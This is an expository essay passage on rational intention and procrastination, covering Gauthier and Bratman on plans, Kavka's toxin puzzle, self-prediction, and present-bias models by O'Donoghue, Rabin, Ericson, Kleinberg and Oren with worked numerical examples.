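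David Gauthier defended keeping to a plan without appealing to a bargain. He argued that an agent should assess a course of action as a whole, so an act can be rational even when another would have better results from that moment on, if it belongs to the best course the agent could have adopted. *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (Fumagalli, 2021) contrasts this with an argument that Michael Bratman made in 1998. Bratman said that an agent may rank courses of action that began in the past, but she controls only what she does from now on, so she should choose among the options still open to her.

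Gauthier and Bratman can both accept that an agent who reliably kept to the best plan would do better overall. But this does not show that each later act would be rational. An agent might also do better if she had a false belief or a phobia, but that would not make the belief true or the fear reasonable. Gauthier also needs to claim that a good enough reason for adopting a plan is a reason for carrying it out.

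Bratman gives plans a more limited authority. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man thinks the values on each side are not comparable, so he could reasonably do either. If he decides to stay and later switches, each decision expresses something he values, but he governs his life over time less than he would have by keeping to his first decision. Bratman compares governing one's life over time to acting with other people. Suppose someone decides in the afternoon how she will answer questions at an interview that evening. In the afternoon, she intends to act through the intention she will have in the evening, and in the evening, she intends to carry out her earlier decision. The two intentions fit together much as the intentions of two people do when they share a task.

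Bratman doesn't think an agent should keep every plan. A law student who comes to have conclusive reasons to switch from criminal law to tort law would merely be stubborn if she refused. Governing oneself over time also requires governing oneself at each moment. For that reason, Bratman says that Ulysses manages himself successfully by having himself tied up but does not govern himself while the sirens sing. Bratman's account gives the young man a reason to stay with his mother, but it offers little help to a sailor who, after hearing the song, wholeheartedly wants to stay on the island.

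### The toxin puzzle

The disagreement is sharper in a case where nobody's preferences change. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), an eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She does not have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

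At first she plans to intend at midnight to drink the toxin and to drop the intention in the morning. But someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink it, so she decides that she will have to drink it after all. Then she notices that by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will only make her ill. Since she can tell tonight that she will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how she can intend to.

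Let M be the value of the million and c the harm of a day's illness. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth M − c, while not forming the intention is worth 0. Since M is much larger than c, she should want to be someone who intends to drink and does. But in the afternoon M no longer depends on what she does, so she compares −c for drinking with 0 for not drinking.

The usual remedies would all work, but the contract forbids them. She may not hire a killer to shoot her if she fails to drink, sign her assets over to a political party she hates, ask a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arrange to forget how the offer works. Promising herself to drink would help only if she were one of the rare people who never release themselves from such promises.

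Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than inner commands that a person can give whenever it pays to give them. The person in his toxin puzzle would be paid a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. He argues that reasons for action limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

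For a naive planner, the best path through this tree is to intend to drink and then not drink, which is worth M. But she cannot intend to drink while planning not to. Professor Procrastinate doesn't face this problem, because she can say yes to the student without intending to write the review. Possibilist planning can therefore lead her into a bad position more easily than it can earn anyone the million.

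Gauthier and McClennen hold that the agent can rationally intend to drink, because intending and drinking belong to the best course she can plan. Kavka and Bratman hold that she can't, because she knows drinking will be pointless when the time comes. Fumagalli agrees with Gauthier about how to assess an intention but denies that every agent can form the intention to drink. Whether it is rational for her to form it depends on how much control she has over her intentions.

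To support his view, Fumagalli replaces the toxin with a payment. The agent gets the million if she intends to give back one dollar after she receives it. Once she has the million, giving back the dollar would leave her slightly worse off, so on Kavka's reasoning she could not rationally intend to do it. Fumagalli finds this absurd because forming the intention would leave her $999,999 better off. He grants that few people could intend to give back $999,999, but thinks that more could as the sum fell.

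The one-dollar case is persuasive partly because most people would return a dollar out of honesty or gratitude, which gives them an ordinary reason to do it at the time. Fumagalli answers by adjusting the payment until it outweighs such motives. That removes the ordinary reason, but it also makes it less obvious that the agent could sincerely intend to pay.

Another objection is that an intention cannot create a reason to carry it out. If it could, a person could make any act reasonable just by intending it. Gauthier replies that the reason to drink comes from whatever made the intention worth forming, here the million dollars. This avoids the circularity, but the million still cannot motivate an agent who counts only future benefits. Fumagalli accepts that a reward for a state of mind sometimes cannot produce it. If the billionaire paid her to believe that she would do something she knew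 to be impossible, wanting the money would not make her believe it.

### Predicting one's conduct and deciding it

The toxin puzzle assumes the agent has good grounds for expecting not to drink. In ordinary life, people often make resolutions and promises when their own record suggests they will break them. Someone who promises to give up smoking may have tried and failed five times. If she expects to fail again, her promise seems insincere, and if she expects to succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence.

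Berislav Marušić tried to solve this problem in his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*. According to *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026), a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, he holds that a person should treat evidence of her own weakness as evidence of how difficult the task will be, and use it to plan rather than to predict what she will do. Other people may expect a sixth failure after seeing her first five, but she can conclude from those five that she needs to stay away from bars for a month. On this view, she is deciding what to do when she promises, so she isn't making a bad forecast.

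Hieronymi accepts that predicting and deciding are different. A tennis player predicts whether she will lose a match by looking at how good her opponent is, but she decides whether to lose it by considering what she would gain. Even if she could predict perfectly what she will do, she would still have to decide. In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists put a chip in someone's brain and tell her truthfully that they will use it to make her go for a walk at lunchtime. To walk intentionally, she still has to decide to do so, for reasons such as the fresh air.

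But Hieronymi thinks that people can use predictions about themselves in deciding what to do. Suppose a woman trusts her best friend's judgement, and the friend is sure that the woman will adopt a child. The woman can be confident that she will adopt and still have to decide whether to do it. A whistle-blower may come forward partly because he predicts that his resolve will hold. Hieronymi argues that if people may rely on evidence that they are steadfast, evidence that they are not steadfast cannot be ruled out simply because it is evidence. This is a good argument against a general ban on self-prediction. It is harder for Marušić to justify a ban that covers only unwelcome predictions.

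Hieronymi also distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to control it. A person with a 30% chance of developing a fatal genetic illness may be unable to change that chance, so she has to plan around it even though the outcome is uncertain. The woman in the adoption example is sure of the outcome, but it still depends on what she decides. When people predict that they will break a resolution, the failure also depends on them, which is why treating it as fixed feels like an evasion.

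Hieronymi says Procrastinate's problem is unreliability more than difficulty. Writing the review might be his easiest option (he is a man in her version) if he could count on himself to do it. He would do best to find a strategy that changes the prediction that he won't write it, such as a side bet. If he can't, he should decline, because ignoring the prediction and simply resolving harder would be irresponsible. She is more sympathetic to Oedipus, who has heard that he is fated to kill his father and never wavers in his resolve not to. He may as well resist, since he has no better strategy.

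A person can also misuse predictions about their own behavior. Hieronymi discusses Stephen White's case, in which a friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now to impress a popular crowd. In another version, he reveals it now because he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm. White objects only to the first Pierre, who uses his expected disloyalty to get something that a loyal friend would have to give up. The same objection applies to Gabi if she buys the tablet today because she wants it and excuses herself by saying she would never have saved the three lives anyway.

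Marušić's proposal also doesn't cover slips and forgetting. Deciding can plausibly settle whether a person will choose to smoke, but it can't settle whether she will remember an appointment, misread a dose or drop a glass. If a nurse has confused two similar labels once in every fifty attempts, her sincere decision to read them correctly is no reason to expect her to do better. Even someone who accepts Marušić's view of promises should predict such failures from the evidence, as an observer would.

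### Failures that resolve could prevent

How much resolve could achieve depends on which part of the follow-through probability it affects. Let m be the chance that an agent remembers her plan, c the chance that she still chooses it if she remembers, and e the chance that she then carries it out without a slip. The follow-through probability is

p = m × c × e.

Resolve acts mainly on c. Even if it raised c to 1, p could not exceed m × e. Suppose m is 0.9, c is 0.5 and e is 0.8, so p is 0.36. In the earlier example of a task worth 10, an agent should accept only if her follow-through probability is above 0.6, so she should decline. Perfect resolve would raise p to 0.72, and she should then accept. But if a client relied on the work, the threshold would be 0.8, and she should decline however resolute she was. To reach that threshold, she would need a reminder, more practice or an easier task.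 A determined agent is more likely to arrange these, but they work by raising m and e.

Resolve is most promising against a passing temptation that will recur. Ainslie, in *“Eyes open” self-control*, argues that willpower without precommitment depends on people's predictions of their own later choices. A dieter who treats today's lapse as a sign of how she will choose tomorrow has more at stake than one dessert. In the earlier example of present bias, when the time came to work, the agent gave up because the task looked worse than doing nothing by 5. A similar task still in the future looked worth 7. If the agent expected to do the next task only if she did this one, working would look better than giving up by 2.

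This answers the objection that the later self has no reason to comply, because it gives her a reason based on the preferences she has at that time. It relies on self-prediction, which Marušić would have her set aside. It also works only while she believes that today's choice is a guide to later ones. If she convinces herself that today is an exception, the extra stake disappears. A one-off offer such as the billionaire's gives her no series of choices to protect.

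Resolve is least effective when what the agent cares about has changed. Suppose a sailor plans to hear the Sirens' song and then leave. However firmly he intends this on shore, if the song replaces what he cares about, including his concern for keeping to his plans, he will remember his decision but see no reason to carry it out. Ropes would still hold him, because they work whatever he wants.

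## Models of procrastination by agents that misjudge their later choices

A naive agent sees no need for resolve or for binding itself in advance. Economists have studied what happens when such an agent makes the same mistaken forecast about its later choices every day.

*Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), by the economist Akerlof, takes its main example from his own life. His friend Joseph Stiglitz visited him in India and, because of limits on carry-on luggage, left behind a box of clothes for Akerlof to send to the United States. Akerlof thought this would take a full day's work. In a passage that Socioproctology's *Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025) reprints, he recalls deciding every morning for over eight months to send the box the next morning. He finally added it to the shipment of another friend who was going home. He thought he delayed because the day's other activities always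 seemed pressing, while those several days away seemed vague, so giving up a day to the box seemed a greater sacrifice if the day was today.

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, restate the example using the multiplier b on present cost. Suppose sending the box costs 10, each day of delay costs 1, and b = 2. Sending it today feels like 2 × 10 = 20. Sending it tomorrow means bearing one day's delay today and doing the work later, which feels like 2 × 1 + 10 = 12. Waiting two days would feel like 13, so the best plan seems to be to wait today and send the box tomorrow. The next morning, the numbers are the same, and the agent postpones again. (Kleinberg and Oren also give a simpler version in which the bias does not apply to the cost of delay. Tomorrow then feels like 11, and the agent still postpones.)

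In general, with a sending cost of c and a daily delay cost of x, the agent postpones whenever bc > bx + c. With c = 10 and x = 1, he postpones if b is above about 1.11. Akerlof also assumed that he could take the box home free at the end of his year in India. With these numbers, he would plan each day to send it the next day, until about ten days before he left, when sending it would no longer be worth the trouble. Each postponement would add only 1, but over a 365-day year the delay would cost 365, compared with 10 for sending the box at once.

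The agent never plans to keep the box for a year. Each morning, it waits because waiting is the first step of the plan that looks best, given its present bias, out of all those it could carry out.

### Chores and treats over four dates

A sophisticated agent avoids Akerlof's mistake, but self-knowledge can also make an agent worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with two problems that use the same four numbers. Over four Saturdays, starting this week, a cinema will show a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and the best of all, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. Both agents have β = 1/2, so anything that happens later counts half as much as it would now.

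In the first problem, the agent has a chore. It must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever date it chooses, so only the cost matters. An unbiased agent acts on date 1, at a cost of 3. The other two compare the cost of acting now with half the cost on the date when they expect to act if they wait:

| Date | Cost now | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
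|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Expects to act on date 2, which feels like 2.5, and waits | Expects to act on date 2, which feels like 2.5, and waits |
| 2 | 5 | Expects to act on date 3, which feels like 4, and waits | Expects to act on date 4, which feels like 6.5, and acts |
| 3 | 8 | Expects to act on date 4, which feels like 6.5, and waits | Would wait for date 4 |
| 4 | 13 | Has to act | Would have to act |

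The sophisticated agent works backward from the bottom of the table. It knows that it would put the report off again on date 3, so waiting on date 2 would mean missing the best film. It therefore writes the report on date 2, at a cost of 5, while the naive agent writes it on date 4, at a cost of 13.

In the second problem, the agent has a coupon for one film and gets the pleasure at once. An unbiased agent waits for the film worth 13. The others now compare the value of today's film with half the value of the one they expect to see if they wait:

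| Date | Value now | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Expects the last film, which feels like 6.5, and waits | Expects the date 2 film, which feels like 2.5, and goes now |
| 2 | 5 | Expects the last film, which feels like 6.5, and waits | Would go, since the date 3 film would feel like 4 |
| 3 | 8 | Expects the last film, which feels like 6.5, and goes now | Would go, since the last film would feel like 6.5 |
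| 4 | 13 | Would go | Would go |

The naive agent sees the film worth 8, while the sophisticated agent sees the one worth 3. The sophisticated agent correctly predicts that it would not wait for the last film, so it has little reason to wait at all. The naive agent wrongly believes that it will wait until date 4, so it waits until date 3.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, when an activity must be done exactly once, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive agent with the same preferences, because the sophisticated agent expects less from waiting. Acting earlier helps when the agent is inclined to act too late, as with a chore, but can hurt when it is inclined to act too early, as with a treat.

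Even a slight bias can cause large losses if it affects many decisions. Suppose a chore takes 1 unit of effort on the first of 26 dates and 10% more on each later date. If β = 0.9, waiting one more date always feels like 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the effort of acting now, so the naive agent waits until the last date and expends about 10.8 units. The sophisticated agent acts on date 2 and expends 1.1. If the same numbers are the values of a treat, the naive agent takes it on date 25, when it is worth about 9.8, while the sophisticated agent takes it on date 1, when it is worth 1.

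O'Donoghue and Rabin give general limits for such losses. If no cost or reward can exceed X, a sophisticated present-biased agent loses at most X(1 − β)/β on a chore, which is X/9 when β is 0.9. A naive agent can lose almost 2X, however slight its bias. For treats, the limits are reversed, so the sophisticated agent can lose almost 2X and the naive agent loses at most X(1 − β)/β. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking these results too literally. The sophisticated agent's loss on a treat depends on a long chain of predictions, each based on the next, and they suspect that some uncertainty about its later choices might weaken the chain.

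Self-knowledge can also make an agent do a chore too early. In another of their examples, someone must write a paper on Friday evening, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday. Writing it means missing televised sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. But a sophisticated agent with β = 1/2 foresees that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday. On Friday, she therefore values waiting at ½(18 − 13) = 2.5 and writing at once at ½ × 12 − 3 = 3. She writes on Friday, for a net value of 9. A naive agent would write on Sunday, for a net value of 5.

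These comparisons change again if the activity has to be done more than once. Suppose treats on three dates are worth 6, 11 and 21, and agents count later treats at half their value. If they can have only one, the sophisticated agent takes the 6 and the naive agent takes the 11. If they must take two, on different dates, the sophisticated agent sees that if it takes one now, it will take the other on date 2, which it currently values at 6 + ½ × 11 = 11.5. If it waits, it will have to take the treats on dates 2 and 3, which it currently values at ½(11 + 21) = 16, so it waits and gets 32. The naive agent takes the 6, expecting to hold out for the 21, but then takes the 11, for a total of 17. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that there is no general rule about which agent does better once tasks become more complicated.

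### Agents that know part of their bias

Most people presumably know something about their own weaknesses, so it matters whether partial knowledge is enough to prevent procrastination. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001), in *Choice and Procrastination*, study a person who is partly aware of her self-control problems. The box shows that even a slight misjudgment of these problems may be enough to make her procrastinate.

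Keep the cost of sending at 10, the daily cost of delay at 1 and b at 2, and suppose that the box must go by some last day. An agent that expects to send it d days from now, if it does not send it today, feels a cost of 2 for today's delay, d − 1 for the later delay and 10 for the work. Waiting therefore feels like 11 + d, compared with 20 for sending the box today. The agent accepts a wait of up to eight days. (At nine days the two are equal, and O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that an indifferent agent acts.)

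A sophisticated agent works back from the last day and finds that, if it still had the box, it would send it nine days before the last day, 18 days before it, and so on. It sends the box on the first of these days, so it never waits more than eight days and its total cost never exceeds 18.

Suppose the agent's multiplier is 2, but it believes that from tomorrow it will be 1.8. It predicts that its later self would compare 18 for sending the box with 10.8 + d for waiting d days, and would accept a wait of at most seven days. So it expects to send the box on one of certain days, spaced eight days apart. The next of these is never more than eight days away, and an eight-day wait feels like 19, compared with 20 for sending the box today, so the agent waits. When the expected day arrives, the following one is eight days off, and the agent waits again. It keeps waiting until the last day, just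 as a fully naive agent would.

If the agent had put its multiplier at 1.9, it would have expected to send the box only on days nine apart, and would have sent it on the first of them. So a small misjudgement can be harmless, while a slightly larger one removes all the protection that self-knowledge gave. The jump is abrupt partly because the agent can act only once a day, but the danger is not limited to this example. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove that in the worst multi-step tasks, an agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive one.

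### A better option that stops an agent from acting

O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2001 model lets the agent choose what to do as well as when to do it. They find that someone may pass up an attractive option because she plans to do something better, which she then never does.

Suppose a naive agent with b = 2 has money in an account that pays no interest, and will need it in 100 days. Moving it to an ordinary fund takes an effort of 3 and earns her 4 a day. All the earnings arrive later, so the bias applies only to the effort. To her, the burden of moving the money today is 2 × 3 = 6, while the burden of moving it tomorrow is 3 plus 4 in lost earnings, or 7. She therefore moves it today and gains 400 − 3 = 397.

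Then a bank offers a better fund, which earns 6 a day but takes an effort of 10 to join. She can move her money only once. She now has three main possibilities:

- The ordinary fund today feels worth 400 − 6 = 394.
- The better fund today feels worth 600 − 20 = 580.
- The better fund tomorrow feels worth 594 − 10 = 584.

Each day she decides to join the better fund the next day, until only five days are left. She then joins the ordinary fund instead and gains 20 − 3 = 17. The new offer leaves her 380 worse off, although she was free to ignore it. A sophisticated agent would have joined the better fund by the second day.

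The ordinary fund was good enough to act on when she had no better option. Once the better fund exists, she compares the ordinary one with the best plan she could carry out, even if she is unlikely to carry it out. The possibilist planner makes the same mistake in the example of accepting a task, but here it leads her to do nothing instead of taking on too much.

The example also helps explain a stranger finding in the 2001 paper, that people may procrastinate more over important goals than over unimportant ones. If the agent had started with only five days until she needed her money, she would have moved it to the ordinary fund at once. With 100 days of earnings at stake, the better fund was worth planning for, and that planning delayed her.

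### Forgetting, reminders and deadlines

All these agents remember what they have to do. *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson 2014) instead models people who choose whether and when to complete a task but may forget it. In this model, a better memory helps people without present bias, but it can harm present-biased people because the risk of forgetting acts as a commitment device.

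For example, suppose Anna is naive, with β = 1/2, and can fill in a form only today or tomorrow to earn 20 at some later time. The form takes an effort of 6 today or 11 tomorrow, when she will be busy. Filling it in today feels worth ½ × 20 − 6 = 4. If she is certain to remember it, filling it in tomorrow feels worth ½(20 − 11) = 4.5, so she waits. But when tomorrow comes, the effort is immediate and filling in the form feels worth ½ × 20 − 11 = −1, so she doesn't do it and earns nothing.

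If Anna thinks she has only an 80% chance of remembering, waiting feels worth 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6, so she fills in the form today and gains 14. Promising her a reminder would make her worse off, because she would then feel safe to wait.

Ben has the same bias and the same 80% chance of remembering, but filling in the form tomorrow would take him an effort of only 7. Waiting feels worth 0.8 × ½(20 − 7) = 5.2, so he waits. If he remembers tomorrow, filling in the form still feels worth ½ × 20 − 7 = 3, so he does it. A reminder raises his expected gain from 10.4 to 13. It helps Ben because only forgetting is likely to stop him, whereas Anna would remember the form and still not want to fill it in. If Anna were sophisticated, she would foresee this and fill in the form today, with or without a reminder.

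Ericson finds that people with a present bias may be better off with reminders they do not expect. An unexpected reminder cannot encourage Anna to wait, since she decides before she knows about it, and it still helps Ben. Leaving people to set their own reminders is less promising, because setting one takes a small effort now for a later benefit, and a present-biased person may put that off too. For someone without the bias, reminders that are easy to set limit the harm from a poor memory.

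Deadlines can help or harm for similar reasons. If the cinema problems ended on date 2 instead of date 4, the naive agent would write the report on date 2, at a cost of 5 instead of 13. But with the coupon, it would compare 3 now with ½ × 5 = 2.5 and see the first film, gaining 3 instead of 8. Akerlof thought that setting schedules and deadlines was an important function of management, which fits the model well for chores.

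Forgetting makes deadlines riskier even for chores. Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of thinking of a task on any given day, and neither expects to forget it. One has no present bias and does the task the first time she thinks of it. The other is naive and always puts it off until tomorrow if he can. Without a deadline, she will almost certainly do it eventually and he never will. With a deadline on the third day, her chance of doing it falls to 87.5%, because she may not think of it in time. His chance rises to 50%, because he acts only on the last day and may not think of it then.

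Imperfect memory also affects how researchers interpret missed deadlines. A researcher who assumed that the naive man had a perfect memory would conclude that he found the task not worth doing, and so would overestimate his present bias. In a calibration exercise, the published version of *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2017) finds that assuming perfect memory biases estimates of present bias, because far fewer people complete a task at the deadline when memory is imperfect.

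### What the models assume

Most of these models assume that the agent knows every cost and reward in advance, and that these do not change. Kleinberg and Oren exclude the person who joins a gym and then breaks a leg, because their model is meant for plans that people abandon when their circumstances are essentially the same. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether circumstances have changed. *Procrastination and Impatience* notes that many psychologists attribute procrastination to anxiety or low self-esteem. Neither appears in the formula with β. An anxious student who would be less anxious tomorrow might have good reason to wait.

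The model also requires the naive agent to keep making the same mistake, like dieters who always expect to start tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that noticing the tendency would always cure it, since people often know they are too optimistic about finishing projects and are still too optimistic about the current one. This makes repeated error more believable, but it does not show that anyone's error would last as long as the model allows.

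The worst-case results about small biases show that an agent with β = 0.99 could lose a great deal if costs rose slowly over enough dates, but they do not show how often people face such a sequence of costs. Researchers also have to measure a person's actual β and her beliefs about it, because the models do not determine either.

An observer often cannot tell from someone's behaviour whether she has a present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a person who gets fat from eating potato chips. She may have a self-control problem, or she may enjoy the chips enough to accept the weight gain. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but only the first implies that she eats too many by her own standards.

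Some choices do rule out the second kind of explanation. Suppose a naive agent with β = 1/2 must do a task on one of three dates, with immediate effort and a later reward. On date 1 the task takes no effort and earns 1, on date 2 it takes 5 and earns 8, and on date 3 it takes 1 and earns nothing. On date 1, acting feels worth ½ and waiting for date 2 feels worth ½(8 − 5) = 1.5, so the agent waits. On date 2, acting feels worth ½ × 8 − 5 = −1 and waiting feels worth −½, so it waits again. On date 3 it has to do the task for no reward, although it could have earned 1 without effort on date 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that no agent with time-consistent preferences would do this, however impatient it was. To use this test, though, an observer must know the effort and reward on each date and be sure that the agent knew them too.

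## What the mistake costs in multi-step tasks, and how redesigning the task helps

Most of the procrastinators described so far had one thing to do and a choice of dates. Many projects have several steps and more than one route to the end, and a few examples cannot show how badly such a project might go. To make the question precise, Kleinberg and Oren represented a task as a directed graph. Each node is a state of progress, and each arrow is a step with a cost. The agent has to get from a start node to a target node, and no path leads back to an earlier node.

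A naive agent is a possibilist planner with a present bias. At each node, it multiplies the cost of the next step by b, adds the unmultiplied costs of all later steps, and picks the path with the lowest total. It takes one step along that path and then recalculates from the new node.

Kleinberg and Oren's first example has three routes, shown here for an agent with b = 2:

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | How it feels at the start |
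|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 36 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 32 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 34 |

The agent takes the first step shared by routes B and C, intending to follow B. At the next node, the rest of B feels like 2 × 8 + 8 = 24 and the rest of C feels like 2 × 2 + 16 = 20. The agent therefore switches to C and ends up with a total of 26, the highest of the three routes.

### The fan

The agent's total cost in that example is 30% higher than necessary. The excess can be far larger in a fan-shaped graph, where the agent can finish from node k at a cost of cᵏ or move on to node k + 1 for free. Suppose that b = 2 and c = 1.9, and that the agent can move on at most ten times. At the start, finishing costs 1 but feels like 2, while moving on and finishing from node 1 feels like 1.9, so the agent moves on. At node 1, finishing feels like 3.8 and finishing from node 2 feels like 3.61, so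 it moves on again. Both perceived costs grow by a factor of 1.9 at every node, so the agent keeps moving on until it reaches node 10, where it has to finish at a cost of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, instead of 1. If it could move on twenty times, the cost would be about 376,000.

Each day's delay in sending Akerlof's box added the same loss, but each deferral in the fan nearly doubles the effort needed to finish, so the loss grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

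Kleinberg and Oren measure such losses by the cost ratio, which is the total cost of the agent's path divided by the lowest possible total. They prove that if the cost ratio is exponential in the size of a large graph, the graph must contain a large fan. Finding the fan may require ignoring the directions of the arrows, merging connected groups of nodes and discarding the rest.

The proof starts from the fact that a naive agent never takes a step that multiplies the true cost of finishing by more than b, because the lowest-cost path from its current position would then look better. With b = 2, the agent therefore needs at least ten steps for the cost of finishing to rise from 1 to 1,000. Along the way, it passes a series of nodes that each had a lower-cost route to the target, and these unused routes form the spokes of the fan.

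Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) give the exact limit on the cost ratio in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*. If a graph contains no fan with k spokes, where k is at least 2, the ratio is at most bᵏ⁻². An agent with b = 2 in a task without a five-spoke fan therefore incurs at most eight times the minimum cost.

A designer can therefore look for a long run of stages at which the agent could still finish, with the cost of finishing rising a little each time. But a fan is harmless if that cost rises fast enough. If c were raised slightly, to 2.1, the agent would compare 2 with 2.1 at the start and finish at once, and its cost would fall from 613 to 1.

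### How much self-knowledge helps

A sophisticated agent with the same bias also finishes this fan at the start. It knows that at node 9 it would defer to node 10, because 1.9 is less than 2. Deferring at node 8 would therefore take it to node 10 and require 1.9² = 3.61 times as much effort, so it would finish at node 8. By the same reasoning, it would finish at every even-numbered node, including the start, which is node 0.

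In their 2016 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times the minimum, however large the graph. The proof works back from the target. Suppose the limit holds at every later node. If the agent took the next step on the lowest-cost path, that step would feel b times as costly as it is, and the rest would cost at most b times the minimum for the rest. This option would therefore feel at most b times as costly as the minimum for the whole task. The agent chooses an option that feels no more costly than this one, and a path's true cost is never more than it feels, so the limit holds at the current node too.

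This guarantee covers the worst case, and a naive agent can do better than a sophisticated one in a particular task. Suppose b = 2, and one route needs 100 units of work now, then either 1 unit at the next step or 1.9 units the step after that. Another route needs nothing now and 201.8 units later. The naive agent expects to do the 1 unit, so the first route feels like 201 units, and the agent takes it. It then puts off the last bit of work and does 101.9 units in all. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, so the first route feels like 201.9 units. It takes the second route and does 201.8 units.

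An agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive one, but overestimating it is safer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if an agent believes its bias multiplier is b′ and the true value is lower, its total cost is at most b′ times the minimum.

The advantage reverses when agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs, as it did with the cinema coupon. If the numbers in the fan were the values of a treat, the sophisticated agent would take the treat at the start and get 1, while the naive agent would hold out until node 9 and get about 323. In any graph, a naive agent collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share. But a sophisticated agent would accept having options removed. If it could rule out taking the treat at node 9, it would know that waiting there led to 613, so it would wait at every earlier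 node too. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that removing a small fraction of the arrows can greatly reduce the worst-case loss in any graph of this kind.

### Why agents give up partway

These agents had to reach the target. Kleinberg and Oren also let the agent earn a reward there and stop at any node where the remaining cost feels larger than the reward. Suppose the first step costs 1, the second costs 4, the reward is 7 and b = 2. At the start, the whole task feels like it costs 2 × 1 + 4 = 6, so a naive agent begins. At the second step, the remaining cost feels like 2 × 4 = 8, so the agent quits. It has incurred a cost of 1 and earned no reward, although finishing would have left it 2 better off.

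A sophisticated agent never quits midway, because it doesn't start a task it wouldn't finish. Here it stays at 0, which is better than losing 1 but worse than gaining 2. With a reward of 8, both agents would finish.

A larger reward can also stop a sophisticated agent from starting. Suppose b = 2 and the first step costs 3. The agent can finish now at a cost of 3, or delay at no cost and finish later at a cost of 5.

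- With a reward of 9, it knows that it would quit if it put the work off, since the last step would feel like 10. It therefore expects to finish promptly. The task feels like 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, and it begins.
- With a reward of 10, it would finish even after a delay, and so it would delay. The task now feels like 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, and it doesn't begin.
- With a reward of 11, it begins, delays and finishes.

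A sophisticated agent always reaches the target if the reward is at least b times the minimum cost, but raising the reward may not help if it stays below that level.

### Reluctance to waste what one has spent

Money and effort already spent can also affect whether an agent quits. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, combine present bias with sunk-cost bias, the tendency to let unrecoverable past costs influence a decision. In their model, an agent that gives up feels an extra loss of λ times everything it has spent so far.

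Suppose b = 2 and λ = 1/2. A yoga class takes an effort of 10 and is worth 19. A basic gym membership costs 1 now and 2 more at the class, while a deluxe membership costs 4 now and nothing later. An unbiased agent buys the basic membership and gains 6. An agent that is naive about both its biases also buys the basic membership, but when the class comes, the effort and fee feel like 24, against a reward of 19. Skipping the class feels like a loss of only 1/2, so the agent stays at home. An agent that knows both its biases buys the deluxe membership. When the class comes, going feels like a loss of 1 and wasting the membership feels like a loss of 2, so it goes and gains 5. A sophisticated agent without sunk-cost bias would not join, because it knows it would skip the class.

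Sunk-cost bias can also do harm. In another example, with λ = 3/4, a student has four weeks to do three projects for a reward of 17.5. Doing one project in a week takes 4 units of effort, and doing two takes 10. A sophisticated student with only present bias does one project in each of the last three weeks, knowing that they would drop out if two were left for the final week. A student who also has sunk-cost bias knows that they wouldn't drop out then, so they would leave two projects until the end. Because present bias doubles the effort of the current week, the work would feel like 2 × 4 + 10 = 18 when they start the first project. That is more than the reward, so the student doesn't enrol.

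An agent that knows about both its present bias and its sunk-cost bias still falls short of the best result by at most (b − 1) times the minimum cost. But working out its own plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The agent's choice at a node depends on the cost it incurred to get there, so it may have to consider a huge number of possibilities. If it is naive about its sunk-cost bias, its losses can be exponential even if it knows all about its present bias. Each cost it incurs makes quitting feel worse, and it may continue long after its total cost has exceeded the reward.

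### Deadlines and fewer options

Removing options can help a present-biased agent, though it never helps an unbiased one. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of a three-week course with two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if the student does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16, and b = 2. She does nothing in the first week, planning to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week, doing nothing feels like 2 × 1 + 9 = 11 and doing a project feels like 2 × 4 + 4 = 12, so she waits again. In the last week, doing both projects feels like 2 × 9 = 18, which is more than the reward of 16, so she drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she does one that week and one in the third, and gains 16 − 9 = 7.

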